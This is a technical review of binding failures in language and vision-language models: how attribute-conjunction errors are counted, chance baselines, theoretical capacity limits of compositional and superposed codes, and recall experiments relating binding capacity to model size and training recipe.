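# Binding capacity limits and attribute-conjunction errors in language and vision-language models

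## What binding is and how a failure is counted

Binding means keeping track of which attribute belongs to which entity. The term comes from psychology and neuroscience. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, describe it as the ability to associate one feature of an object, such as its colour, with the same object's other features, such as its shape and location. The "binding problem" is the question of how a brain does this without mixing up the features of different objects. Language models face the same problem, as do vision-language models, which take images as well as text. When the input contains several similar entities, both kinds of model sometimes answer with an attribute that is present but belongs to a different entity.

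A picture of a red square and a blue circle has the same list of features as a picture of a blue square and a red circle: red, blue, square and circle. A system that recorded only this list could not tell the pictures apart, even if the list was accurate. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for models that handle images and text, gives an example of the resulting mistake, in which a model is shown a red cube and a blue sphere and accepts the caption "a blue cube and a red sphere".

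*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns this contrast into a definition using two binary codes. The feature code F records which features occur anywhere in the scene, and the object code O records which whole objects occur. For the features red, blue, square and circle, F is 1, 1, 1, 1 for both pictures. For the objects red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle, O is 1, 0, 0, 1 for one picture and 0, 1, 1, 0 for the other. If Z is whatever a model has computed from the picture, the mutual information I(O; Z) measures, in bits, how much Z reduces uncertainty about O. Some of that reduction may come from the feature list alone, so the paper also defines I(O; Z | F), the reduction that remains once F is known. If the two pictures are equally likely, F doesn't help distinguish them, and identifying the pairing provides exactly one bit of information.

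From here on, "binding" means only the information about which attributes belong to which entity, not the list of attributes and entities present. This definition doesn't specify how a model stores that information. For example, a model might reuse one code for "red" in every red object (a compositional code) or have a separate code for "red square" (a conjunctive code).

### The same problem in text

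Suppose a note says that Alice must sweep, Bob must cook, and Carol must phone the bank. To say what Bob must do, a reader has to know which chore goes with which name. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, use a passage in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and ask for Bob's city. A model may have learned in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but it can get the pairing of Bob with Thailand only from the passage, so it must hold that pairing in its temporary state and not in its trained weights.

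Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) simplify the task further in *Legible Failures*. Each trial pairs eight nouns with eight action words and lists the pairs as "entity: obligation". It then adds 64 random tokens as interference and ends with a query of the form "The task for … is:". A computer draws new pairs for every trial, so a model can't infer the action word from the noun in the query alone. The load, K, is the number of pairs a model must keep apart at once, which is 8 here.

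### Where a model could keep the pairing

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a long row of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. Within a layer, a mechanism called attention lets each token take in information from the tokens before it, more from some than from others. The activation at the last token of the question determines the answer, so any information the answer depends on has to reach that token.

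*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports an experiment on questions such as which box the medicine is in. Blocking attention from the last token to the queried entity, only in layers 11 to 16, lowered accuracy from 98 to 37 percent. Also blocking attention to the token right after the entity lowered accuracy to 6 percent.

Tokens in these models cannot attend to later tokens, so in "Bob: cook", the activation at "Bob" cannot hold "cook". *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) makes this point and adds that the activation at "Bob" can still hold an address, which a later activation then associates with "cook". The name may therefore play a part in the pairing even if its activation does not contain the chore.

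Most vision-language models attach an image encoder to a language model. The encoder divides the image into patches and computes a vector for each. A connector, usually a small network, converts these vectors into the format of the language model's tokens, and the language model processes them together with the question. Chodavarapu (2026) observes in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* that none of the common designs has a component for binding. The language model's attention layers have to attach a colour to the right object.

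CLIP, an image-text matching model that OpenAI released in 2021, instead condenses the whole image into one vector and the whole caption into another, and scores the match by how closely the two point in the same direction. If the image vector encoded only which features were present, the captions "a red square and a blue circle" and "a blue square and a red circle" would match a picture of either scene equally well. CLIP's score uses the image encoder's summary token, a single vector for the whole image, while a language model usually receives the encoder's spatial tokens, one for each patch. Evidence that one kind of token lacks binding therefore does not show that the other kind lacks it too.

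### Looking inside: probes and interventions

One of the two ways researchers examine activations is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the activations of a model whose weights stay fixed. Ravulapalli and colleagues, for example, train a probe to predict the correct action word from the activation at the end of the query. They fit the probe on 200 of their 600 trials, choose the layer using another 200, and score the probe on the remaining 200, so that neither the fitting nor the choice of layer can inflate the score. A linear probe adds up the entries of the activation with fixed weights, while other probes use more flexible functions. Huang and colleagues compare linear, quadratic, deep-network and attention-based probes. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information in a form that kind of probe can read, but not that the model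 uses it.

An intervention tests whether the model uses the information in an activation. The experimenter changes the activation in the middle of a run and checks whether the answer changes as predicted. In Feng and Steinhardt's basic procedure, the experimenter runs the model on the passage about Alice and Bob, saves its activations, and then runs it on a passage with other people and countries. The experimenter replaces the activation at "France" with the one at the first country of the second passage, leaves the rest unchanged, and asks where each person lives. If the answer for Alice changes to the capital of the new country and the answer for Bob stays the same, then the copied activation carried the country, and whatever ties Alice to the first-mentioned country survived the swap.

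An experimenter can also add a chosen direction to an activation instead of copying a whole activation. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) added directions for visual concepts and got models to treat a red flower as blue.

### Four kinds of wrong answer

A conjunction error, which many papers call misbinding, gives an entity an attribute that belongs to another entity in the same image or text. If a picture shows a red, a white and a blue car in that order, and a model is asked the colour of the middle one, "red" is a conjunction error because it is the colour of the car next to it. The model could also miss the middle car and reply that there are only two, misread the white paint as silver, or invent a colour, such as green, that nothing in the picture suggests, but these are not conjunction errors.

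Accuracy does not distinguish the four. "Silver" and "green" are equally absent from the row, so we can't tell from the reply alone whether the model misread a color or invented one. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) handles the corresponding problem for whole objects with follow-up questions. If a description leaves out an object, the experimenters ask whether the model can see something near a certain landmark. A "no" counts as a detection error. If the model does see something, they ask it to name the thing, and a wrong name counts as a recognition error. They reserve "hallucination" for an object that is not in the scene and is not a wrong name for something that is.

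Conjunction errors are easier to identify when someone has labelled every object beforehand. *InstaBind-Lite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this for 524 photographs, each with groups of three to six objects of the same class. A wrong answer that matches another member of the group counts as misbinding, and one that matches no member counts as "out-of-set". The two commercial models tested had similar accuracy, 80.1 percent for Gemini-3.5-Flash and 81.5 percent for Qwen3-VL-Plus, but misbinding accounted for 29 percent of Gemini's wrong answers and 50 percent of Qwen's.

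Conjunction errors can include mistakes that are not binding failures. A white car in shadow can look blue, and if another car in the row is blue, the misreading counts as a conjunction error. A guess that happens to name another car's color also counts. How often guessing alone would produce these errors depends on how many answers are available.

### Two chance levels

In Ravulapalli and colleagues' task, the model picks from a pool of 25 action words, eight of which occur in the trial. A system that guessed at random from the whole pool, without using the input, would be right 4 percent of the time. Another 28 percent of its answers would look like conjunction errors, because they would name one of the other seven words in the trial.

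Suppose a system has registered which eight attribute words occurred but not which noun each belongs to. If it guesses among the eight, it will be right 12.5 percent of the time on average, and every mistake will be a conjunction error. This accuracy, 1/K when all the attributes differ, is the present-set baseline. A score of 10 percent is well above the pool's chance level but is not evidence of binding, because a system with only a list of the words could reach it. Ravulapalli and colleagues therefore compare their results with 0.125.

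Choosing a baseline is less simple when the load varies. Ravulapalli and Chadha plot accuracy against K, the number of pairs, and use a fixed baseline of 0.04 because the present-set baseline, 1/K, would change with K. This can make a score at a light load look better than it is, since the present-set baseline for two pairs is 50 percent.

Some things have typical colours, so a model can sometimes guess the colour of an object in a photograph without seeing it. Chodavarapu's benchmark offers three answers to each question, which makes chance 33.3 percent. When a plain gray image replaced the photograph, the open model Idefics2-8B still got 54.3 percent of the colour questions right. For natural images, the score without the image is therefore a better baseline than chance. The text task avoids this problem by drawing its pairs at random.

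### Illusory conjunctions in people

Psychologists encountered the same error, and the same problem with guessing, decades earlier. *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (Treisman and Gelade, 1980) proposed that the visual system registers simple features such as colour and orientation early and across the whole visual field at once, but needs focused attention, one location at a time, to join them into objects. In one experiment, people searched for a green T among brown Ts and green Xs. Their search times were consistent with checking the items one by one, at about 60 milliseconds per item. When the target had a unique colour or shape, each extra item added only about 3 milliseconds. The theory also predicted that without focused attention, features would sometimes combine incorrectly, forming "illusory conjunctions".

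Treisman and Schmidt tested this in 1982 in *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects*, whose opening pages give the example of seeing a green rose in a red vase. They briefly showed people coloured letters along with two digits, and people had to report the digits before the letters. Treisman later reported in *Visual Coding of Features and Objects* that people paired a colour with the wrong letter on about a third of trials, nearly as often as they got a combination right.

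To allow for guessing, Treisman and Schmidt compared these reports with reports of features that had not appeared. Henderson and McClelland (2020), in *Intrusions into the shadow of attention*, calculate this correction for displays with two coloured letters and four possible colours. A person who guesses the target's colour will name the other letter's colour (a conjunction error) a quarter of the time and an absent colour half the time. They therefore estimate the rate of illusory conjunctions by subtracting half the rate of absent-colour errors from the rate of conjunction errors. In their first experiment, 7.9 percent of reports were conjunction errors and 5.9 percent were absent-colour errors, which gives an estimate of about 5 percent.

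The effect remains after the correction, but its cause is disputed. Henderson and McClelland attribute many published cases to crowding, the interference between items close together in the visual field, which occurs even when people have plenty of time to look. An answer that looks like a binding failure can instead come from poor spatial resolution.

### Two questions

People usually avoid conjunction errors by attending to one object at a time. They make these errors when they can't do so, which suggests that they can keep only a limited number of objects apart in a single glance. A natural conjecture is that models have a similar limit. As K rises, recall falls and conjunction errors become common. Do these errors reveal a finite binding code, a representation that can hold only a limited number of pairings?

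Recall alone cannot settle it. Ravulapalli and Chadha show why with a small formula. Let s be the probability that the model retains the pairing, a the probability that it gets at the pairing once retained, and b the chance level. If the model guesses whenever either step fails, its recall is

p = b + (1 − b) · s · a.

With b = 0.04, a recall of 0.52 means that s · a = 0.5. The model may have lost half the pairings and read out the rest perfectly (a storage failure), or kept them all and read out only half (an access failure). Both failures produce the same answers, but only an access failure is compatible with a code that has spare capacity.

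Telling the cases apart requires looking at the activations. A probe trained on them sometimes does no better than its baseline, which could mean that the binding is absent or only that this particular probe could not detect it in those activations.

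## Theory: why shared representations should limit the number of bindings

Suppose a system has to represent six shapes, each of which can be any of six colours. A compositional code needs 12 directions in activation space, one for each colour and each shape, and represents a red square as the sum of "red" and "square". A conjunctive code needs 36, one for each combination, and its representations of "red square" and "red circle" share nothing. Adding a third feature with six values, such as texture, would raise the number of directions to 18 for the compositional code and 216 for the conjunctive code.

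The difference matters most for learning. A system with a compositional code that has been exposed to red squares and blue circles can represent a red circle by combining its existing representations of red and circle, and whatever it has learned about red things carries over. A system with a conjunctive code needs a new representation for the red circle, and nothing it has learned about other objects carries over.

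The compositional code can become ambiguous when a scene has more than one object. If the system simply adds the features, a red circle and a blue triangle give the same sum as a red triangle and a blue circle, as Plate (1995) points out in *Holographic Reduced Representations*. A conjunctive code represents the two scenes as sums of different directions.

Campbell and colleagues argue that the binding errors of vision-language models imply compositional codes, because objects would not interfere with each other if the models had a separate representation for every combination. If so, extra training on crowded scenes would fix the errors only by replacing shared directions with dedicated ones, which would make the models generalise less well. But binding errors do not seem to be enough to imply compositional codes. A conjunctive code, which gives each combination its own direction, also produces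 interference if it has too few dimensions. For example, 36 directions can all be at right angles only in a space of 36 or more dimensions, so in a space of 12 some of them must overlap. A model could also store every combination perfectly and then read out the wrong one.

### Capacity as the price of generalising

In the 2021 manuscript *No Coincidence, George*, Frankland, Webb and Cohen argue that the narrow limits of human working memory are a consequence of compositional codes. People constantly encounter new scenes, so they need a slowly learned vocabulary of features and a fast way to associate those features afresh in each scene. The manuscript models this fast association with a Hopfield network, a set of two-state nodes that stores several patterns in the same connections. Given part of a pattern, the network settles into a stored pattern that matches it.

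A network of N nodes has 2^N possible states, but it can hold only about N/(2 log N) patterns at once before recall breaks down. A network of 256 nodes has about 10^77 possible states but can hold only 16 patterns if the logarithm is base 2, or 23 if it is natural. A system that can represent almost any single item may therefore be able to represent only a handful at once.

A revised version of *No Coincidence, George*, by Frankland, Webb and colleagues, traces the cost to the distance between codes. If noise flips some of the bits in a code, a decoder can still recover it, provided that the flips number fewer than half the bits separating it from its nearest neighbour. Take 1,000 bits for the 36 coloured shapes. A standard ceiling on the smallest distance between M codes of L bits, the Singleton bound, is L − log₂M + 1, which allows conjunctive codes to be 996 bits apart. A compositional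 code spends 500 bits on colour and 500 on shape. A red square and a red circle then agree on all the colour bits, and just under 500 bits at most can separate them. (A tighter bound for binary codes lowers 996 to about 514 and 500 to about 300.)

Similar features usually get similar codes too, which is useful because someone who knows that red berries are poisonous will also be wary of orange ones. But if the six colours are evenly spaced along a line within their 500 bits, neighbouring colours differ in only 100 bits.

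One of the revised paper's simulations isolates the effect of similarity between values. Each item pairs one of 256 values on one dimension with one of 256 on another, and the simulation stores the two values side by side, so every binding is correct by construction. The task is to report one value of an item when given the other. With almost no similarity between values, performance reaches the maximum, which is 8 bits for a set of 256 items. As similarity grows, performance falls to about 3 bits at most, enough to distinguish eight items, however large the set. So a system can have every binding right and still return another item's value, because the cue matches several items about equally well.

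The revised paper also simulates a standard memory test, in which people see coloured squares and then judge whether one has changed colour. The network's accuracy is nearly perfect up to three or four squares and then declines steeply, much as people's does. The network has no memory slots, so this bend is poor evidence for a fixed number of slots, although many psychologists have taken it as such. The precision of what the network retrieves declines with each added square, a pattern that other psychologists cite as evidence for a continuous resource.

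Frankland and colleagues expect similar limits in transformers when the input is a novel combination. But a Hopfield network stores all its patterns in one set of connections, whereas a transformer keeps a separate activation for each token, so a longer list has more vectors to represent it. The argument therefore applies only where several pairs have to share something: an image encoder's summary token, the activation at the end of a question, or the directions that mark which pair a token belongs to. According to the paper, a system can get around the limit by learning dedicated codes for combinations it meets often, as people do when they remember a string of digits as a date, or by processing objects one at a time.

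### A formal trade-off

*Bound by semanticity* (Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues, 2025) gives exact formulas for the tension between generalising and identifying. K items are drawn at random from a space of stimuli, such as hues on a colour wheel. In the generalising task, a system sees a further stimulus, the probe, and has to say which item is closest to it. In the identifying task, the probe is one of the K items and the system has to say which one. The system treats two stimuli as similar if they lie within a distance ε of each other, and as unrelated otherwise. It picks at random among the items similar to the probe, or among all K items if none is similar.

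Let b be the share of the space that lies within ε of a stimulus. With two items, the probabilities of a right answer are

generalising: 1/2 + b − b²

identifying: 1 − b/2.

In the identifying task, the other item falls within ε of the probe with probability b, and the system then guesses at random. In the generalising task, the system is always right when exactly one item lies within ε, which happens with probability 2b(1 − b), and otherwise guesses at random. When b is close to zero, the system identifies almost perfectly and generalises at about chance. Generalising accuracy peaks at b = 1/2, where the system scores 75 percent on both tasks. Accuracy on both tasks falls as b increases further.

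With K items, the probability of identifying the right one is (1 − (1 − b)^K)/(bK), which is close to 1/(bK) for large K. At b = 1/2, the probability is 75 percent for two items, 47 percent for four and 25 percent for eight. At b = 0.1, the probabilities are 95, 86 and 71 percent.

The present-set baseline is also 1/K, so this result does not show a capacity limit being reached, although the paper describes it as a sharp collapse in capacity. At b = 1/2, the system scores about twice the baseline with eight items and would do the same with eighty, because it rules out the half of the items that are too unlike the probe and guesses among the rest.

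The formulas assume a sharp cutoff at ε, no noise, and a uniform space in which b is the same everywhere. The finite resolution is essential, because if similarity decayed exponentially with distance and the system could compute it with perfect precision, a steeper decay would improve both tasks without limit. The exact shape of the similarity function matters less. A small network that Nurisso and colleagues trained to judge distances on a circle learned a similarity that falls off roughly linearly. For that shape, identification at b = 1/2 is about 85 percent instead of 75.

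They also asked three open language models which of two people was born closer to a given year, and performance got worse as that year moved away from both birth years. This result supports the assumption of finite resolution but does not test the predicted decline as K increases.

A more serious restriction, acknowledged in the paper, is that the representations are not compositional. Each item is a single point, so it has no separate features to bind. The result is relevant to binding if the items a model confuses are the labels it uses to tell pairs apart.

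### Storing several pairs in one place

A model could keep its shared directions and add something that marks which of them go together. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 to do this by multiplication. Let a vector a stand for an entity and a vector b for its attribute, each with d entries and length one. Their tensor product is a d-by-d table whose entry in row i and column j is the product of entry i of a and entry j of b. The memory is the sum of the tables for all K pairs. To find out what goes with the first entity, the system multiplies this sum by a₁, which yields

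b₁ + (a₂·a₁) b₂ + … + (a_K·a₁) b_K.

The dot product a₂·a₁ measures how much the two entity vectors overlap, from 0 when they are at right angles to 1 when they are identical. If all the entity vectors are at right angles to one another, the answer is exactly b₁, and there is room for d pairs. If they overlap, the other attributes leak into the answer, each in proportion to how much its entity vector overlaps with a₁. A strong enough leak produces a conjunction error.

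A tensor product needs d² numbers for vectors of d entries, and Plate notes that the size grows exponentially when one structure nests inside another. His own scheme, holographic reduced representations, reduces the table to d numbers by summing its entries along the diagonals, an operation called circular convolution. The memory is again a sum, now of K vectors. A second operation, circular correlation, approximately reverses the convolution. Applying it to the memory and an entity vector gives a noisy version of the matching attribute vector. The system then compares this noisy vector with every known attribute vector and outputs the closest.

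For large K, the noise in any candidate's score has a variance of about K/d. Plate draws each entry of each vector at random with mean 0 and variance 1/d, which makes the vectors about one unit long. The dot product of two unrelated vectors is a sum of d products, each with mean 0 and variance 1/d², so it has mean 0 and variance 1/d. Decoding turns each of the K − 1 irrelevant pairs into what is effectively another unrelated vector, which adds 1/d to the variance of the score. The wanted pair comes back distorted, which adds a little more variance.

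Extending Plate's figures for two pairs to K pairs gives the full expressions for the variance, which are (K + 5)/d + 4/d² for the right attribute's score and (K + 1)/d + 2/d² for the score of an attribute not in the memory.

With eight pairs, the right attribute scores 1 on average and a wrong one scores 0. When d = 512, K/d is 0.016 and the standard deviation is about 0.13 (the full expressions give 0.16 for the right attribute and 0.13 for a wrong one). A given wrong attribute then outscores the right one less than once in a million tries. When d = 30, the standard deviation is about 0.52 (0.66 and 0.55 by the full expressions), and each of the seven or more wrong attributes outscores the right one about one time in eight.

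In these formulas, d is the number of dimensions the binding code uses, which need not equal the width of the model. A language model whose activations have thousands of entries would behave like the 30-dimensional memory if it kept its bindings in 30 of those dimensions. However, the calculation assumes random vectors, and training may find ones that interfere less. For example, eight entity vectors can all be at right angles to each other in eight dimensions, and a tensor product built on them would have no interference.

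The two schemes also produce different mistakes. In a tensor product, the unwanted part of the answer consists of the other attributes in the memory, so wrong answers tend to be attributes from the list. In Plate's scheme, convolution scrambles the other attributes into something close to random noise, so any given attribute outside the list is nearly as likely to be the wrong answer as one on it. Attention is closer to the tensor product, because it returns a weighted mixture of what other tokens contain. A model that superposes its bindings makes conjunction errors if the entities' codes overlap or if something else restricts its answers to the list, but superposition alone does not guarantee them.

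### The spacing of addresses

If each fact stays at its own tokens, the model only has to find the right place to read. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, proposes that language models find it by order of mention. Given the list "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear.", asking about Bob moves the activation at the end of the question to a fact address that stands for "the second fact", whatever the list is about. The model then reads what the text states for that fact.

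Zhou's Proposition 3.9 relates errors to the distance between addresses. Suppose the activation lands on the right address plus Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ in every direction, and the model reads the fact whose address is nearest. Let δ be the distance from the right address to its closest neighbour. For an error, the noise has to carry the activation more than halfway to some other address. For the closest neighbour this has probability Q(δ/2σ), where Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x, and for any other address it is no higher. With K addresses, therefore,

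Q(δ/2σ) ≤ error ≤ (K − 1) Q(δ/2σ).

The error lies between 2.3 and 6.8 percent for four addresses with δ = 4σ, and between 6.7 and 46.8 percent for eight addresses with δ = 3σ.

The second range is so wide because the error rate depends on how the addresses are arranged. If the eight addresses are evenly spaced along a line, one in the middle has two close neighbours and an error rate of about 13 percent. If all eight are equally far from one another, which takes seven dimensions, the rate is about 25 percent. The spacing can also be uneven, as in the models Zhou measured, where the later addresses in a list lie closer together than the early ones.

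The proposition strictly concerns activations that an experimenter has shifted from one address to another, but the same reasoning applies to an ordinary question if the noise and the readout are as described. Both assumptions are idealisations. Under them, every error is a conjunction error, because the model always reads some fact from the list, and also an error of access, because the right fact remains in the text's activations.

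### What the rival accounts predict

These theories suggest four reasons why recall falls as the load rises: a fixed number of slots, a crowded continuous code, interference between similar items, and a failure of access. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for an example of each of the first three. The slot model stores six pairs, and its answer about any other pair is a guess among the attributes present. The crowded code spreads addresses evenly along a line of length 21σ, so eight addresses are 3σ apart. Its figures are averages over the whole list. The similarity model is from Nurisso and colleagues, with b = 0.1.

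| Load (K) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six slots | 100 | 100 | 78 | 41 |
| Crowded line of addresses | 100 | 100 | 88 | 55 |
| Confusion of similar items | 95 | 86 | 71 | 51 |
| Present-set baseline | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 6 |

With C slots, recall should be flat up to K = C. Above that, the model holds a fraction C/K of the pairs and guesses the rest, so K50 is 2C, provided chance is defined as the present-set baseline. A K50 of 12 would then indicate six slots. Because storage is all or nothing, a pair in a slot should be stored as reliably at a load of 12 as at a load of 2. When the model guesses, its wrong answers should be spread evenly over the other attributes in the list, with no preference for neighbours or similar items.

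A crowded continuous code can produce a curve of almost the same shape. In the example, recall is perfect at four pairs and has clearly dropped at eight, although no slot has filled up. The wrong answers are more informative than the curve, because in a crowded code they should come mostly from the nearest addresses. If addresses follow the order of mention, these are the facts just before and after the right one. The model's margin for the right answer should also shrink before its accuracy falls, and moving the addresses apart should restore recall for the same number of pairs. If the model superposes its pairs in a single vector, as in Plate's scheme, the errors should also include attributes from outside the list.

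If similarity causes the errors, the number of pairs matters only because a longer list is more likely to contain items that resemble each other. Recall should then fall gradually, starting from the lightest loads, and it should change when an experimenter keeps K fixed and varies how similar the items are. Campbell and colleagues propose measuring this with feature triplets, which are sets of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. For example, a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and the expected error is a yellow X.

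Shared features can also hide errors. If a model swaps the colours of two green objects, its answer is still right, so a test has to use a feature that differs between the similar objects.

A failure of access does not imply any particular curve of recall against K. Recall may fall with K because more facts compete for the model's attention, or it may depend mainly on the length of the text, the position of the fact or the wording of the question. The wrong answers should usually be other attributes from the list, and they may be systematic, for example always the first one mentioned. Crowded addresses should produce the same errors, and both explanations are true if the addresses crowd together at the question, because the code is then crowded and the failure is one of access. Unlike a storage failure, an access failure should be reversible by a change at the question that leaves the stored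 facts alone.

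## Recall tests of language models as the number of entities grows

Ravulapalli and Chadha measured how recall falls as load increases in open language models of up to 12 billion parameters. The task has the same form as the list of nouns and action words in the first section, but the number of pairs (K) and the number of filler tokens (D) vary. The model's answer is whichever of the 25 action words, or "obligations", it scores highest, which rules out refusals and other words. Chance is again 4 percent.

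The paper summarises each recall curve by its midpoint, the load at which recall has fallen halfway from the model's single-pair accuracy to chance. For a model that gets 96 percent of single pairs right, this is the load at which recall is 50 percent. The paper reports the midpoint as either k*, the smallest tested load at which recall is below the halfway level, or K50, which comes from fitting a smooth S-shaped curve to recall at all the tested loads. K50 can therefore fall between two tested loads.

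Small values of either statistic mean little, because the paper keeps chance at 4 percent even when there are few pairs and the present-set baseline is far higher. A system that only guessed from a list of the obligations present would always be right when there was one pair. Halfway between that and chance is 52 percent, which the system would reach at 1/0.52, or about 1.9, pairs. A system without any binding would therefore have a K50 of about 2, and a k* of 3 is only slightly better.

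### Size and training recipe

To estimate K50, Ravulapalli and Chadha tested 12 models of up to 3 billion parameters with as many as 64 pairs. One of them, OLMo-2-1B, was still above halfway at 64. The other 11 roughly follow a power law,

K50 = c · N^0.820,

where N is the number of parameters and c is a constant. Doubling the size of a model multiplies its K50 by about 1.8, and size accounts for 73 percent of the variance (on a log scale). The confidence interval for the exponent runs from 0.674 to 1.251, so the true multiplier could be anything from 1.6 to 2.4. The interval is wide because the 11 models come from only four families, and models of the same family are not independent evidence. The law also still needs a test on new models, since Ravulapalli and Chadha found it after looking at the data.

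The curves fall gradually. The fits give the share of single-pair performance remaining at load K as 1/(1 + (K/K50)^β), where a larger β means a steeper fall. Across the 11 models, β ranges from 0.5 to 1.8. A six-slot memory that guessed among the words present for all other pairs would have a β of about 2 around its midpoint, which is steeper than any of the models' curves. This counts against a fixed number of slots, but not decisively, because performance would also fall more gently if the number of slots varied from trial to trial.

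Steepness also affects which of two models looks better. Suppose one model has a K50 of 40 and a β of 0.5, and another has a K50 of 10 and a β of 1.8. Measured by K50, the first has four times the capacity, but it retains three-quarters of its single-pair performance only up to 4.4 pairs, while the second does so up to 5.4. In the actual data, models with a higher K50 tend to have shallower curves, so K50 may overstate their advantage in tasks that need nearly perfect recall.

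The k* statistic is coarser but covers more and larger models, with 29 from ten families. In the Pythia family, k* is 3 at 410 million parameters, 4 at 1.4 billion, 6 at 2.8 billion, and 4 at both 6.9 billion and 12 billion, so size makes almost no difference over a 29-fold range. In the newer Qwen2.5 family, k* is 3 at 0.5 billion parameters, 10 at 1.5 billion, 24 at 3 billion, and 16 at 7 billion. The tests stopped at 24 pairs, so the 3-billion model may be able to handle more. The drop at 7 billion doesn't fit a simple relationship between k* and size.

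Ravulapalli and Chadha associate the contrast with the training recipe, meaning everything that differs between generations of models, including data, tokenizer, optimizer and architecture. The median k* is 3 for recipes from before 2023 and 16 for newer ones. Training a model to follow instructions does not seem to explain the contrast, because OLMo-2-7B has a k* of 16 both before that training and after each stage of it.

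However, the newer models in this sample are also larger. Eight of the 12 newer models have about 7 billion parameters, while only three of the 17 older ones have more than 6 billion. Of those three, Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B have a k* of 4, but OPT-6.7B reaches the limit of 24.

In the smaller K50 sample, recipe makes no detectable difference after accounting for size, but the sample was poorly suited to detecting one. It includes only three newer models, all with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, while the gap between Pythia and Qwen2.5 is widest from 3 billion upwards. It also excludes a fourth newer model, OLMo-2-1B, because its K50 was too high to measure, which biases the result against the newer recipes.

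The two statistics also differ for individual models. OPT-1.3B has a k* of 10 but a K50 of 38.1. The GPT-2 models have a k* of 3, but Ravulapalli and Chadha left them out of the K50 results because the models' accuracy on a single pair was too low when retested. A difference of a few pairs between models is therefore weak evidence of a difference in capacity.

A low K50 does not necessarily reflect a limit of the architecture. Ravulapalli and Chadha also trained a transformer with 4.98 million parameters directly on the task, and it learned to handle about 3.7 pairs. The power law predicts 0.14 pairs for a model of this size, but the 26-fold difference does not measure a gain in capacity, because the 3.7 comes from the share of training runs that succeeded at each load, and a K50 below 1 is impossible by definition. The experiment does show that a tiny network can learn to keep several pairs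 apart when trained to do so. Among successful runs, doubling the number of pairs multiplied the training steps by four to six.

### Filler between the facts and the question

A block of 256 filler tokens lowers recall even when there is only one pair to remember. The median model lost 14 percent of its single-pair accuracy, with losses ranging from under 2 percent for Qwen2.5-1.5B to 54 percent for Pythia-410M.

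Whether filler also reduces capacity depends on which single-pair accuracy is used to set the halfway point for K50. The median model retains 0.535 of its K50 when that accuracy is measured without filler, so capacity appears to halve, but it retains 0.963 when the accuracy is measured with filler, so capacity hardly changes.

An example shows how both can be true. Suppose a model recalls a single pair 96 percent of the time without filler and 73 percent with it, and chance is 4 percent. In both conditions, performance above chance falls to two-thirds of its single-pair level at five pairs and to half at ten. Without filler, recall at ten pairs is 50 percent, halfway between 96 and 4, so K50 is 10. With filler, recall at ten pairs is 38.5 percent, halfway between 73 and 4, so K50 is still 10 relative to the new ceiling of 73 percent. Relative to the original ceiling of 96 percent, K50 with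 filler is 5, because recall has already fallen to 50 percent at five pairs.

In this example, the filler reduces recall by the same proportion at every load, and the apparent halving of capacity comes entirely from the lower ceiling. The measurements are compatible with this explanation but do not prove it, partly because the two medians cover different sets of models (11 and 9). The original ceiling is the better reference for practical use, because someone who needs 50 percent recall gets it for only half as many pairs.

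Ravulapalli and Chadha also varied the amount of filler while keeping the number of pairs at eight. Recall in eight models ranged from 27 to 96 percent without filler and from 10 to 31 percent with 256 tokens of it. The lowest result, 10 percent, is below the present-set baseline of 12.5 percent. The models with the highest recall without filler were not consistently the most resistant to it.

### What a recall curve leaves open

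These curves don't show whether the failure occurs in storage or access. In the formula from the first section, p = b + (1 − b) · s · a, recall depends on storage (s) and access (a) only through their product. The recall of 0.52 discussed there could therefore result from losing half the pairings, from failing to access half of them, or from any mixture of the two with the same product, such as s = 0.8 and a = 0.625.

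Testing more loads does not separate the share stored, s, from the share of stored items accessed, a, because u = (p − b)/(1 − b) gives only their product at each load. A model that stores a share u and accesses everything it has stored produces the same curve as one that stores everything and accesses a share u. For the same reason, recall accuracy alone cannot distinguish an effect of filler on storage from one on access.

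Ravulapalli and Chadha tried to predict which trials a model would fail from the position of the queried pair in the list and the overlap between the entities' vectors. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing scores 0.5. Position alone scored between 0.593 and 0.843 across the seven models tested, and adding overlap barely changed the score, by between −0.0005 and +0.0048.

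Overlap between entities' vectors also did not predict which wrong answer a model gave. If models confused entities with similar vectors, their wrong answer should often be the obligation of the entity that overlaps most with the queried one. This happened in 12 to 19 percent of failures, compared with 20 percent expected by chance. Models also gave the obligations of neighbouring pairs no more often than chance, although addresses crowded along a line should produce those errors.

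This is evidence against the simplest versions of both theories, but the vectors came from the entity's own token, which precedes its obligation, so they don't measure similarity among the representations that the model uses at the question. The filler may also have changed the pattern of errors. These models did best on the pairs at the start of the list, whereas *Mixing Mechanisms* found good recall at both ends. That paper could also predict wrong answers by combining position with other mechanisms, which a later section describes.

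Models with less overlap tend to have a higher k* (correlation −0.52). But the 29 models come from only ten families, and models with newer recipes tend to have both less overlap and a higher k*. Differences in recipe could therefore explain the correlation, even if overlap causes no errors.

Adding pairs also lengthens the text and increases the average distance between the queried pair and the question, so K50 does not separate the effects of pair count, text length and distance. Ravulapalli and Chadha propose varying the number of pairs while keeping the text length and the position of the queried pair fixed, but their experiments do not do this.

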